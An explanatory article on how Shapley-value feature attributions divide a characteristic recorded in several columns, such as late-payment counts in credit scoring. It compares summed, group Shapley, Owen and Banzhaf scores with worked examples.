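# When to group input features in an explanation of a model's prediction

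## Feature attributions and the question of what to score

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model by giving each input a positive or negative score for its part in the output. Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that a loan applicant will default, and the bank refuses a 30-year-old applicant based on that estimate. The applicant's file shows five payments made 30 to 59 days late, two made 60 to 89 days late and two made 90 or more days late. It also shows the applicant's income and card utilisation (card balances as a share of card limits), which is 101%. The bank must explain the refusal, as the law in some countries requires. Should the explanation show three scores for late payment, or one?

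The late-payment counts, utilisation and age are those of a real borrower in *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024), the paper that poses this question most directly. A *feature* is one input variable of the model, such as the number of payments 90 or more days late. A *characteristic* is the real-world property that one or more features describe, here the applicant's record of late payment. An *attribution* is the score that an explanation gives to a feature, or to several features jointly, for its part in one prediction. A *feature group* is a set of features that receives one joint attribution, and a *partition* assigns every feature to exactly one group. One partition of this borrower's six features leaves each feature by itself and gives six scores. Another groups the three late-payment counts, leaves utilisation, income and age separate, and gives four scores.

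### The Shapley value

The best-known way to compute attributions comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". According to the short history in *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), Štrumbelj and Kononenko first used the method to explain model predictions in 2010, and it became popular after a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee. In this use, the features are treated as the players and the prediction as the earnings.

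The calculation needs a *value function*, written v, which gives the model's output when only some set S of the features is known. Begin with nothing known. Reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in the output at the moment of its arrival. The credit depends on the order, so go through every possible order and take the average. For feature i among n features, this comes to

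φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change that feature i makes on joining S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With two features the fraction is always 1/2, and the sum is short enough to do by hand. Take an invented model that uses only the count of payments 90 or more days late and the utilisation. Let its estimated probability of default be:

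- 5% with nothing known
- 27% with only the late-payment count known
- 12% with only the utilisation known
- 50% with both known

If the late-payment count comes first, it adds 22 percentage points and utilisation then adds 23. If utilisation comes first, it adds 7 and the late-payment count then adds 38. The Shapley value of the late-payment count is (22 + 38)/2 = 30 points, and utilisation's is (7 + 23)/2 = 15 points.

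Exact computation takes much longer as the number of features grows. Six features have 720 possible orders and ten have about 3.6 million, so software usually works from a sample of the sets.

The two scores add up to 45 points, the gap between the prediction of 50% and the reference of 5%. Shapley values always sum to the prediction minus the output with nothing known, a property usually called efficiency or completeness. Two features that make the same difference to every set they could join get the same score (symmetry), and a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero (the dummy property). The formula above is the only one that has these three properties and also makes the scores for the sum of two games equal the sums of the scores for each game.

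This uniqueness result is a large part of the method's appeal, but it is easy to rely on too much, because the theorem takes v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers had built v from a model in many different ways, each producing its own "unique" and sometimes very different scores.

### What the model outputs when a feature is unknown

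Most models cannot run without a value for income, so a missing value has to be replaced, usually in one of two ways.

One is to substitute a *baseline*, a reference input whose values stand in for whatever is unknown. If x is the applicant's file, x′ the baseline and f the model, then v(S) is the output of f with the features in S taken from x and all the others from x′. The percentages in the two-feature example come from a value function of this kind. Behind them is a logistic regression, the standard statistical model in credit scoring, with

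log-odds of default = −3 + (payments 90 or more days late) + (utilisation).

A logistic regression adds up its inputs on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. The applicant has two such late payments and a utilisation of about 1, and the baseline is zero for both. With nothing known, the log-odds are −3 (5%). Knowing only the late-payment count raises them to −1 (27%), knowing only utilisation raises them to −2 (12%), and knowing both raises them to 0 (50%).

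On the log-odds scale, the late payments add 2 whichever feature comes first. On the probability scale, they add 22 percentage points when utilisation is at its baseline and 38 when it is at the applicant's value. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. The same model can therefore have an interaction on one output scale and none on another.

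The choice of baseline affects the scores. Chen and colleagues set every baseline value to zero. This is sensible for the late-payment counts, where zero means a clean record, but not for age, where it means a newborn. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on anything the applicant cannot change. Age would then score zero, and the whole difference in prediction would be attributed to features the applicant can change. If no single baseline is compelling, one can draw many from the data and average the results, a variant that much of the literature calls *marginal* Shapley values.

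*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced a rival method, *integrated gradients*, that also uses a baseline. It moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant's values and scores each feature by adding up the output's sensitivity to it along that line. These scores also sum to the prediction minus the baseline output, but they can differ from Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the cube of the sum of two features, with values 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero. The Shapley formula divides the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, the same 5-to-1 ratio as the values. The method needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out the tree ensembles common in credit work.

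The other main way to fill the blank is to ask what the known features imply about the unknown ones. Here v(S) is the *conditional* expectation of the output, its average over people who share the applicant's values on the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a model does not use age, and its predicted log-odds of default rise by 1 for each standard deviation that income falls below average. Age and income are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.5. The applicant is two standard deviations below average on both.

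If we measure the output from its average, it is 0 when neither feature is known. Knowing only the income brings it to 2. Knowing only the age suggests an income one standard deviation below average, which brings the output to 1. With both known, the output is 2. Age therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and income gets (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. A baseline value function with the average applicant as its baseline would give age 0 and income 2.

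The general result for a linear model with two standardised features is in Rozenfeld (2024), *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. With coefficients β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ, the score of feature 1 is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

and whatever the term in ρ adds to one feature it takes from the other. When ρ is zero the term vanishes and the conditional and baseline scores agree, provided the baseline is the average.

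Giving age a score is mathematically consistent with the dummy property, which requires irrelevant features to get zero. Rozenfeld explains that the property concerns the value function, not the model, and knowing someone's age does change the expected output. Sundararajan and Najmi still see a practical danger, because an auditor who wants to confirm that a model doesn't use some feature could see a sizeable score and conclude that it does. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, they found that the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

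They also found the conditional version fragile when it is estimated by averaging over the matching rows of the training data. If the applicant's exact income, utilisation and so on occur nowhere else in the data, fixing the first feature leaves only the applicant's own row, so that feature is credited with the entire difference. Each feature comes first equally often across the orders, so every feature gets the same average score, whatever the model does. Smoothing the data helps, but it is unclear how much to smooth.

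Researchers disagree about which value function to prefer. Rozenfeld rejects the conditional version because it treats a correlation as a cause. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues object to marginal values because they require running the model on combinations of features that never occurred in training and may be impossible. Rozenfeld, who defends marginal values, concedes this point and gives the example of a driver's licence held by someone under 16. They disagree partly because the scores serve different purposes. Baseline and marginal scores describe how the model computes its output from its inputs, whereas conditional scores describe how much each fact about the applicant would change one's expectation of that output.

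Usage is also inconsistent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but almost all the software that Jullum, Olsen and colleagues surveyed computes the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined v conditionally, but its estimation method also computed the marginal version. Readers should therefore check which kind a reported "Shapley value" is.

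Both value functions accept any set of features, so the players need not be single features. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) uses whole groups as the players. A related score, the Owen value, also divides each group's share among its members.

### The Give Me Some Credit data

Much of the work on grouping in credit scoring uses one public dataset, Give Me Some Credit, which the prediction-contest website Kaggle released in 2011. It has 150,000 rows with known outcomes, one row per borrower, and ten features (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026, *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*). The model has to predict whether the borrower fell 90 or more days behind on a payment within two years. The right-hand column below gives the values for the applicant introduced at the start of this section.

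| Feature | What it records | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days late | Times 30–59 days past due, but no worse, in the last two years | 5 |
| 60–89 days late | Times 60–89 days past due, but no worse, in the last two years | 2 |
| 90 or more days late | Times 90 or more days past due | 2 |
| Utilisation | Balance on cards and personal credit lines, divided by the credit limits | 1.01 |
| Debt ratio | Monthly debt payments, alimony and living costs, divided by gross income | 0.57 |
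| Monthly income | Income per month | 4 (presumably thousands) |
| Open credit lines and loans | Number of loans and lines of credit, including cards | 11 |
| Real estate loans | Number of mortgages and other property loans | 0 |
| Dependents | Family members who depend on the borrower | 4 |
| Age | Age in years | 30 |

The words "but no worse" mean that a payment that ends up 70 days late belongs only in the 60–89 count, not also in the 30–59 count. The three late-payment features therefore count different events.

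Only 6.68% of the 45,000 borrowers sampled in OpenML's *Give-Me-Some-Credit-Sampled* (2024) defaulted. Income is missing for 8,972 borrowers and the number of dependents for 1,160, although Poretschkin and Naeven report missing values only for income.

Researchers also clean the data in different ways, so results on the same dataset may not be strictly comparable. Poretschkin and Naeven drop age and dependents on ethical grounds. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) leaves out age, removes every row with a missing value and caps late-payment counts at four, so this applicant's five would become a four. The version in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) has 120,268 borrowers.

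Poretschkin and Naeven turn two logistic regressions on these data into scorecards, tables that assign points to each range of each feature. Each additional 20 points doubles the odds that the borrower will not default. On the card with hand-chosen ranges, the applicant gets −27 points for utilisation. The three late-payment counts get −29 points for 30–59 days, −25 for 60–89 days and −35 for 90 or more days. The bank could list these three rows separately in its explanation or combine them into a single row of −89.

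## How one characteristic is divided among several scores

Keeping the three late-payment rows on that scorecard separate does little harm, because a reader can add them up and get the figure a combined row would show. But many readers will only look at which row is largest, and with Shapley values even a careful reader can't always recover the joint figure by adding. The examples below show both problems in models small enough to work out by hand. In these examples, the columns in which the data file records a characteristic change, but the predictions stay the same.

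### Three copies of one feature

A model might compute the log-odds of default by adding a separate contribution from each feature. For one applicant, late payment adds 0.6, utilisation adds 0.4, and inquiries (recent checks of the applicant's credit file by lenders) add 0.3. If the three features are statistically independent and the baseline is the average applicant, the order in which the features are introduced makes no difference, and the conditional and baseline value functions agree. The Shapley values are then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so late payment is the main reason for the high estimate.

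Suppose the file holds the late-payment count in three identical columns. Under the conditional value function, knowing one copy means knowing all three, so the first copy added gets the whole 0.6 and the other two get nothing. Each copy comes first among the three in a third of all orders, so its score is 0.2. Utilisation and inquiries keep their 0.4 and 0.3. The late-payment count is still the largest cause of the estimate, but its three copies rank below both. With only two copies, each would score 0.3, which is still below utilisation.

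The baseline value function takes no account of the columns being identical. It gives one copy the applicant's value while the others stay at the baseline, so each copy's score depends on the weight that the model puts on it. Many different weightings produce the same predictions:

| | One feature | Three copies, conditional | Three copies, baseline, only copy 1 used | Three copies, baseline, mixed weights |
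|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment, copy 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Late payment, copy 2 | – | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Late payment, copy 3 | – | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Inquiries | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Applicants could not tell these models apart by their decisions. With the mixed weights, however, an explanation would show one record of late payment counting in this applicant's favour. The weighting a model learns depends partly on chance during training, and it may change when the bank retrains the model.

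Real features are seldom exact copies, and when they only overlap, conditional scores divide the contribution only partially. For example, a linear model might use one late-payment feature, which contributes 0.6, and ignore a second, for an applicant who is equally far from the average on both. By the formula for two correlated features in the previous section, the ignored feature receives a fraction ρ/2 of the 0.6, where ρ is the correlation. The used and ignored features score 0.45 and 0.15 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.36 and 0.24 at 0.8. Once the correlation passes two-thirds, the late-payment feature that the model uses scores less than utilisation.

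Jullum and colleagues write that in larger models, the joint contribution of highly dependent features is spread over many small Shapley values. To recombine them, readers have to know how the features depend on one another. Jullum and colleagues consider this an overwhelming task with more than a few features.

### One fact in two columns

A very common way of preparing data creates columns that are close to exact duplicates. Most models need numbers, so analysts often use *one-hot encoding*, which turns a category into a set of columns, one per possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of a medical model with the columns smoker=yes and smoker=no. A non-smoker has 0 in the first and 1 in the second. An explanation of this person's low risk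 of lung cancer may give both columns a high score, in effect counting the same fact twice. It may also give one column a high score and the other a low score, which is no easier to interpret.

Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds when smoker=yes is 1 and subtracts 0.7 when smoker=no is 1. Compared with a baseline smoker, a non-smoker gets −0.5 for the first column and −0.7 for the second. If a second model adds 1.2 for smoker=yes and gives smoker=no zero weight, the difference between smokers and non-smokers is the same, but the scores are −1.2 and 0. The conditional value function starts from the population average instead of from a smoker. If a quarter of the population smokes, the non-smoker's log-odds are 0.3 below that average in both models, and each column gets −0.15 because either column alone shows whether the person smokes.

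Computing the baseline scores also requires running the model on a person who is neither a smoker nor a non-smoker, and on one who is both. This is harmless in an additive model, where each column's effect is the same whatever the other contains. In a more flexible model, the split between the two smoker columns could depend on how the model treats people who cannot exist. A model learns little about such inputs in training, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

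A characteristic with more categories is divided among more scores. The US census survey data that Hwang and colleagues used has eight race categories, so race can get up to eight scores. With a biased lending model, a White applicant might get a large positive score for race=White being 1 and another for race=Black being 0. Under the conditional value function, the scores will usually be unequal as well, because a 1 for race=White determines the other seven columns, while a 0 for race=Black rules out only one category. To estimate the total effect of race, Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of all its columns. This works perfectly for the non-smoker, whose two baseline scores add up to −1.2 in both models, but it works less well when the characteristic interacts with others.

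### When the total changes as well

Suppose a model outputs 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "accept". An applicant has both a record of late payment (A) and high utilisation (B), while the baseline applicant has neither and is accepted. A and B score 1/2 each by symmetry, whether refusal requires both or either is enough.

Now let the file record late payment in two columns, A1 for a payment 30 to 59 days late and A2 for one 90 or more days late. The applicant has both. There are four simple rules the model could follow, all of which treat B as one feature:

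| The model refuses on | B's arrival is decisive if B comes | A1 and A2, each | A in total | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 and B together | last | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| any one of A1, A2 and B | first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B together with A1 or A2 | second or last | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B alone, or A1 and A2 together | first or second | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The output can only change from 0 to 1, so in each order exactly one feature causes the change when it is added, and that feature gets the full credit of 1. Each Shapley value here is therefore the share of orders in which that feature causes the change. B is equally likely to be added first, second or last, which gives its score directly, and A1 and A2 divide the rest.

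The pattern is easier to understand if we ask when late payment as a whole takes effect. As a single column, it takes effect before B in half of the orders. If it is split into two columns and either is enough, it takes effect with the first, which comes before B in two-thirds of orders. If both columns are necessary, it takes effect only with the second, which comes after B in two-thirds of orders. Taking effect later is an advantage when refusal requires both characteristics, because the later one completes the set, while taking effect earlier is an advantage when one characteristic is enough. Late payment therefore gains from the split if its two columns relate to each other in the same way as A relates to B, and loses if they relate in the opposite way.

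The same idea gives an exact formula. Let c be the *complementarity* of A1 and A2, meaning how much more they add together than the sum of what each adds alone:

c(without B) = v(A1, A2) − v(A1) − v(A2) + v(nothing)

c(with B) = v(A1, A2, B) − v(A1, B) − v(A2, B) + v(B)

Writing out the Shapley values for three features and for two, and subtracting, shows that the split changes A's total by

[ c(with B) − c(without B) ] / 6.

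When all three features are necessary, c is 0 without B and 1 with it, so the total rises by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. When B must combine with A1 or A2, c is 0 without B and −1 with it, so the total falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, showed that, with any number of players, two players gain by merging when the other players reduce the complementarity between the two, and lose when the others increase it. The conference version, Segal (2000), breaks such agreements down by timing, much as above. One kind of contract delays a player's contribution until a partner arrives, and the pair gains if the delayed player complements the others. Another kind brings the contribution forward, and the pair gains if that player can substitute for the others.

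This also explains why the three copies in the additive model still added up to 0.6. Copies interact strongly, since the second adds nothing once the first is known, but they interact to the same extent whether or not utilisation is known. Besner (2021), in *Disjointly productive players and the Shapley value*, proves a narrower result that is easier to check. If two players don't interact, whichever other players are present, merging them changes neither their total nor any other player's score. The late-payment rows on a scorecard meet that condition as long as the explanation is in points.

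In an explanation in probabilities, however, copying a feature can change the characteristic's total score. In the previous section's two-feature example, the late-payment count added 22 percentage points when utilisation was unknown and 38 when it was known, so it scored 30 points. Utilisation scored 15. If the probabilities behind these scores came from a conditional value function and we add an exact copy of the late-payment count, the complementarity of the two copies is −22 points without utilisation and −38 with it. Late payment's total therefore falls by (38 − 22)/6, or about 2.7 points, to 27.3, and each copy gets 13.7. Utilisation rises to 17.7 and becomes the largest single score, although neither the applicant's utilisation nor the prediction has changed.

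Under the baseline value function, a model that uses only one of the copies gives the copies scores of 30 and 0, and utilisation 15. A model that puts half the weight on each copy gives all three columns 15, because each moves the log-odds by 1. So the same applicant, with the same 50% estimate, could learn that late payment mattered twice as much as utilisation, that three things mattered equally, or that utilisation mattered most.

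Kumar and colleagues worked out the general algebra for an exact copy. They compared a model of three features, two of them always equal, with a two-feature model that gives the same output for every real input. The copied feature's score in the smaller model matched neither its own score in the larger one nor the sum of the two copies' scores, and the remaining feature's score changed too. According to their formulas, copying raises a characteristic's total score if the characteristic has more effect alone than after the other feature is known, and lowers it if the characteristic has less.

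### How large the gain can be

A data market might pay each provider the Shapley value of its data for a model's accuracy. A provider could then register under several false names to earn more. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) quantify this gain.

They start with n providers, all indispensable: the value is 1 if everyone takes part and 0 otherwise. Each provider gets 1/n. One of them then divides its data among k names in such a way that all k are indispensable. There are now n + k − 1 names with equal claims, and the provider collects k of the shares. Its payment has grown by the factor

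[ k / (n + k − 1) ] ÷ [ 1/n ] = nk / (n + k − 1).

With n = 2 and k = 2, this ratio is 4/3, matching the rise from 1/2 to 2/3 in the table. With ten providers and three names, it is 2.5. It approaches k as n grows, so when there are many providers, one who uses three names earns nearly three times as much. Burnat and Davidson conclude that no scheme can both pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and guarantee that no provider profits from using false names.

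Gains were smaller in a more realistic setting. Burnat and Davidson simulated eight providers whose data went into a logistic regression. One provider's payment grew by factors of 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78 when it used two, three and four names, whereas the formula gives 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91 for eight providers. Burnat and Davidson describe this as a qualitative match, and the gains do rise with the number of names as predicted, but they are much smaller than the formula's. The shortfall is unsurprising because a classifier trained on only seven of the providers' data is rarely worthless.

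The arithmetic comes from the Shapley value, so it applies to features as well as to data markets. It holds exactly for models that multiply their inputs. A bank may calculate the expected loss on a card as the probability of default times the balance (ignoring anything it recovers). With a baseline of zero, the result is zero until both are known, so each gets half. If the file records the balance as a credit limit and a utilisation, each of the three factors gets a third, and the balance gets two-thirds in total. Kumar and colleagues find the same equal division when the value function averages over independent features with a mean of zero, even if one factor is far larger than the rest.

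By symmetry, the formula also holds where any single feature is enough. It does not hold for the other two rules in the table, where splitting a characteristic lowers its total, so a characteristic with many columns doesn't always have a larger total. There is also no counterpart to the greedy provider, because people usually choose the columns of a credit file for reasons unrelated to explanations, though someone could choose an encoding to conceal something.

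As a remedy, Burnat and Davidson propose grouping matching data into clusters and computing Shapley values for the clusters instead of the names. When the provider spread duplicated data over false names, its payment rose by a factor of 1.74 under ordinary Shapley values, but clustering reduced the factor to 0.96. When the provider divided its data without duplicating any, clustering by similarity did not help, and the factor stayed at 1.61, because nothing in the data showed that the pieces had one owner. The same problem arises with features, because two columns, such as credit limit and utilisation, may describe one characteristic without being statistically similar.

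### Merging and splitting in game theory

Game theorists found this much earlier, usually when asking whether players should join forces. In 1977 John Harsanyi pointed out that bargainers who merge tend to weaken their position. If three people must all agree before they can share a sum of money, each can expect a third. If two of them send one negotiator, the pair becomes one of two parties and gets half, down from two-thirds. According to Besner, Harsanyi noted that this happens under every rule that shares out the full amount and treats identical players alike.

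One explanation, from Chae and Heidhues, is that the pair has exchanged several "rights to talk" for one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, designed a bargaining procedure that preserves those rights by making a coalition's chance of being the proposer proportional to its size. In a three-player example under the usual rules, two of the players could expect 109/96 each on their own but 108/96 each as a pair. Under the new procedure, they could expect 112/96 each as a pair. This may be fair to people who form a union, but it would defeat the purpose of grouping features, because a characteristic's weight would again depend on how many columns it filled.

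Voting is a closer parallel to credit decisions. Haller (1994) showed in *Collusion Properties of Values* that in some votes where members have unequal weights, two members who agree to act as one have a lower combined Shapley value than before. A scorecard with a cut-off is a weighted vote, with points as weights, and all four rules in the table can be written that way. For example, if B is worth two points and each late-payment column one, a cut-off of three means the bank refuses applicants who have B and at least one of A1 and A2. If the cut-off is two, B alone is enough for refusal, as are A1 and A2 together. So adding up the late-payment scores is safe when explaining the applicant's points, but not when explaining the decision the bank bases on those points.

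The best-known candidate for a way of dividing the output without this problem is the *Banzhaf value*, which averages a player's contributions over all sets of other players with equal weight, whereas the Shapley value averages over orders. Besner relates that Ehud Lehrer characterised it in 1988 partly by the property that merging two players into one leaves their combined score unchanged. In the rule that needs A1, A2 and B together, each of the three has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so late payment keeps its 1/2. But B drops from 1/2 to 1/4, and a quarter of the output is left unassigned. The combined score is also preserved only for pairs. Under Burnat and Davidson's formula, a provider with three indispensable names gets a total of 3/8, less than the 1/2 it would get under one name.

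Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, prove that under any rule that shares out the whole amount and ignores the players' names, players can gain by merging or splitting in some games. Their proof regroups the players of a three-player game in two ways and shows that if no one could ever gain by merging or splitting, one pair would have to receive both 4 and 4.5. The result holds even for games in which a player never contributes less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one.

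They also show that the Shapley value can fail in both directions within that class. In one four-player game, each player gets 9/4, and two who merge raise their combined payoff from 4.5 to about 4.67. In a three-player game where full cooperation yields a bonus, merging lowers the combined payoff. In 2000, Derks and Tijs studied the case closest to feature groups, in which the players are divided into groups that all merge at once. According to Knudsen and Østerdal, Derks and Tijs found conditions under which a given group profits. Whether a group profits depends on how the groups interact, so there is no general answer.

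### Whether a copy deserves its small score

A score as small as 0.2 can seem correct for each copy of the late-payment count, because each copy adds little to the other two.

This is partly right, but 0.2 is an odd measure of what a copy adds. The bank would lose no information by deleting one of the three columns, and it would have the full 0.6 if it kept only that one. The score of 0.2 is an average of 0 and 0.6, weighted by how often each situation comes up when features are added in random order. If the bank is deciding whether to stop paying a supplier for one of the columns, the relevant number is 0. If it is considering dropping all three, the relevant number is 0.6.

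The score of 0.2 correctly describes one column's average contribution over all orders. But readers want to know about the characteristic, and because of the column's label they may read the score as the contribution of the whole characteristic. They would then wrongly conclude that late payment mattered less than inquiries in this model. Hiding every late-payment column lowers the log-odds by 0.6, while hiding the inquiries lowers them by 0.3.

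Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and others to use causal knowledge and count only orders in which causes come before their effects. A copy that is only an effect of another feature then gets a score of zero, and the original is credited first. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows, or assumes, about the causes. It's also hard to see which of three late-payment counts would cause the others.

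They also describe a case where the distinction between column and characteristic matters legally. Suppose a model's data include a sensitive feature and an innocuous-looking one that is perfectly correlated with it. An auditor who treats only the sensitive feature as a player might find a score of 0.6. Another auditor, who treats both columns as players in the same model, would find 0.3 for the sensitive feature under the conditional value function. Both calculations are correct, but only the first score reflects how far the model relies on the sensitive characteristic. The second auditor would have to score the two columns together to get it.

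## Three ways to score a group of features

An auditor who wants one score for two columns can score each column and add the results to get a *summed attribution*. The auditor can also treat the columns as a single player, so that both values are known or neither is, to get a *group Shapley value*. The *Owen value*, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divides the group Shapley value among the group's features. For the sensitive feature and its perfectly correlated twin, the summed attribution and the group Shapley value are both 0.6, but in many other cases the two differ.

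### A game with three features

The numbers in this example come from *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024), which contains a three-player game with every value written out. To stay with credit scoring, let feature 1 be the number of payments 30 to 59 days late, feature 2 the number 90 or more days late, and feature 3 the utilisation. Let v be the number of percentage points by which the known features raise the estimated probability of default above the baseline:

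| Known features | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

Features 1 and 2 form the late-payment group, and utilisation is a group of its own. Three features can arrive in six orders, and each feature adds the following in each order:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Utilisation | Late payment in total |
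|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The summed attribution of a group G is simply

Sum(G) = Σ φᵢ, over the features i in G,

where φᵢ is the ordinary Shapley value. Averaging each column over all six orders gives 2.5 for feature 1, 4 for feature 2 and 3.5 for utilisation. Late payment therefore gets 6.5.

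The group Shapley value uses the same formula as the ordinary one, with groups in place of features. If there are m groups,

Φ(G) = Σ [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(T ∪ G) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T of other groups, |T| counts the groups in T, and v(T) is the output when all the features in those groups are known. With two groups there are only two orders. Late payment adds 5 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so it gets 7.5. Utilisation adds 0 or 5 and gets 2.5.

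The Owen value of feature i in group G applies the Shapley weights twice, once between groups and once within G:

Ωᵢ = Σ Σ [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |K|! (g − |K| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(T ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ K) ]

Here T again runs over the sets of other groups, K runs over the sets of i's fellow members in G, and g is the number of features in G. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the Owen value as a two-step process in which the groups first play against each other for their Shapley values and the members of each group then divide their group's value. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) describes it as an average over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. These orders are the first four rows of the table, and their averages are 3 for feature 1, 4.5 for feature 2 and 2.5 for utilisation.

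| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Late payment in total | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, summed | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Group Shapley value | – | – | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Owen value | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The two Owen scores for late payment add up to the group Shapley value, as they always do. In any order that keeps the group together, its members jointly add what the group adds as a single player. The intermediate values, such as v(1) and v(1 and 3), enter one member's score with a plus sign and the other's with a minus sign, so they cancel.

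The individual scores also change order. Utilisation ranks second among the three features by Shapley value and last by Owen value, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

### Where the missing point went

The difference between the totals is easier to understand if we split the game into pieces, each counted only when certain features are all known. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* gives the breakdown: 2 points for feature 2 alone, 3 points for features 1 and 2 together, 6 points for features 1 and 3, 5 points for features 2 and 3, and −6 points for all three. When every feature is known, all the pieces count and add up to 10.

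The Shapley value splits each piece equally among the features it needs. The group Shapley value splits it equally among the groups those features belong to, and the Owen value then splits each group's share equally among the group's features in that piece. Summing Shapley values and scoring the group jointly give late payment the same total for the first four pieces. They differ only on the −6 piece, which needs three features, two of them in the late payment group. Summing gives late payment −4 from that piece, while joint scoring gives it −3.

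More generally, summed and joint scores can differ only because of pieces in which one group has more features than another. If a piece needs one feature from each of two groups, both methods give each group half of it, which matters for the simulations below.

Whether a group with more columns should get a larger share of such a piece depends on what the players are. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) defends the larger share with a property called group proportionality, under which a group's score should be proportional to its size if every player is indispensable. The summed Shapley value is the only group score with this property and six other standard ones. Proportionality seems fair for workers or voters, since two indispensable people deserve twice as much as one. But an explanation based on columns in a credit file needs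 to avoid giving a group a larger share just because it has more columns.

The Owen value has the drawback that it can give interchangeable features different scores when they are in different groups. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) lists its classical properties, which include equal treatment of interchangeable features within a group and of interchangeable groups. Suppose a refusal requires features 1, 2 and 3 together, and only features 1 and 2 are grouped. Their Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although the model treats all three alike. A reader who compares utilisation with one late-payment count would be misled by these scores.

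*Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) also describes an alternative to the Owen value for dividing a group's score, the *two-step Shapley value*. It gives each member its Shapley value in a game played by the group alone, then splits the rest of the group's score equally. In the example, features 1 and 2 would get 1.5 and 3.5 in the first step, and an equal split of the remaining 2.5 points would raise them to 2.75 and 4.75. The total is still 7.5, so the choice between the two methods doesn't affect an explanation that shows only groups.

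### When adding up is safe

Jullum and colleagues proved that the summed attribution and the group Shapley value are equal under two conditions. The first is that the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group:

f(x) = f₁(features in group 1) + … + fₘ(features in group m).

The functions can be as complicated as one likes, and features may interact freely within a group. The second condition is that the groups are statistically independent of each other, though features in the same group may be correlated. Both scores of a group G are then

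f_G(x_G) − E[ f_G(X_G) ],

the value of the group's own function for this applicant minus its average.

The proof uses the fact that, if both conditions hold, revealing a late-payment count changes only the expected value of the late-payment function. The size of the change may depend on which other late-payment counts are already known, but not on what is known about features outside the group. The change is therefore the same whether utilisation is revealed before, after or between the late-payment counts. The individual scores are also the Shapley values of the group's own function, so they can be computed without the other features.

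The first condition rules out interactions between groups. The refusal rule that requires both late-payment columns and high utilisation violates it, with a summed score of 2/3 and a joint score of 1/2. A logistic regression meets the condition when its output is expressed in log-odds, but not in probabilities.

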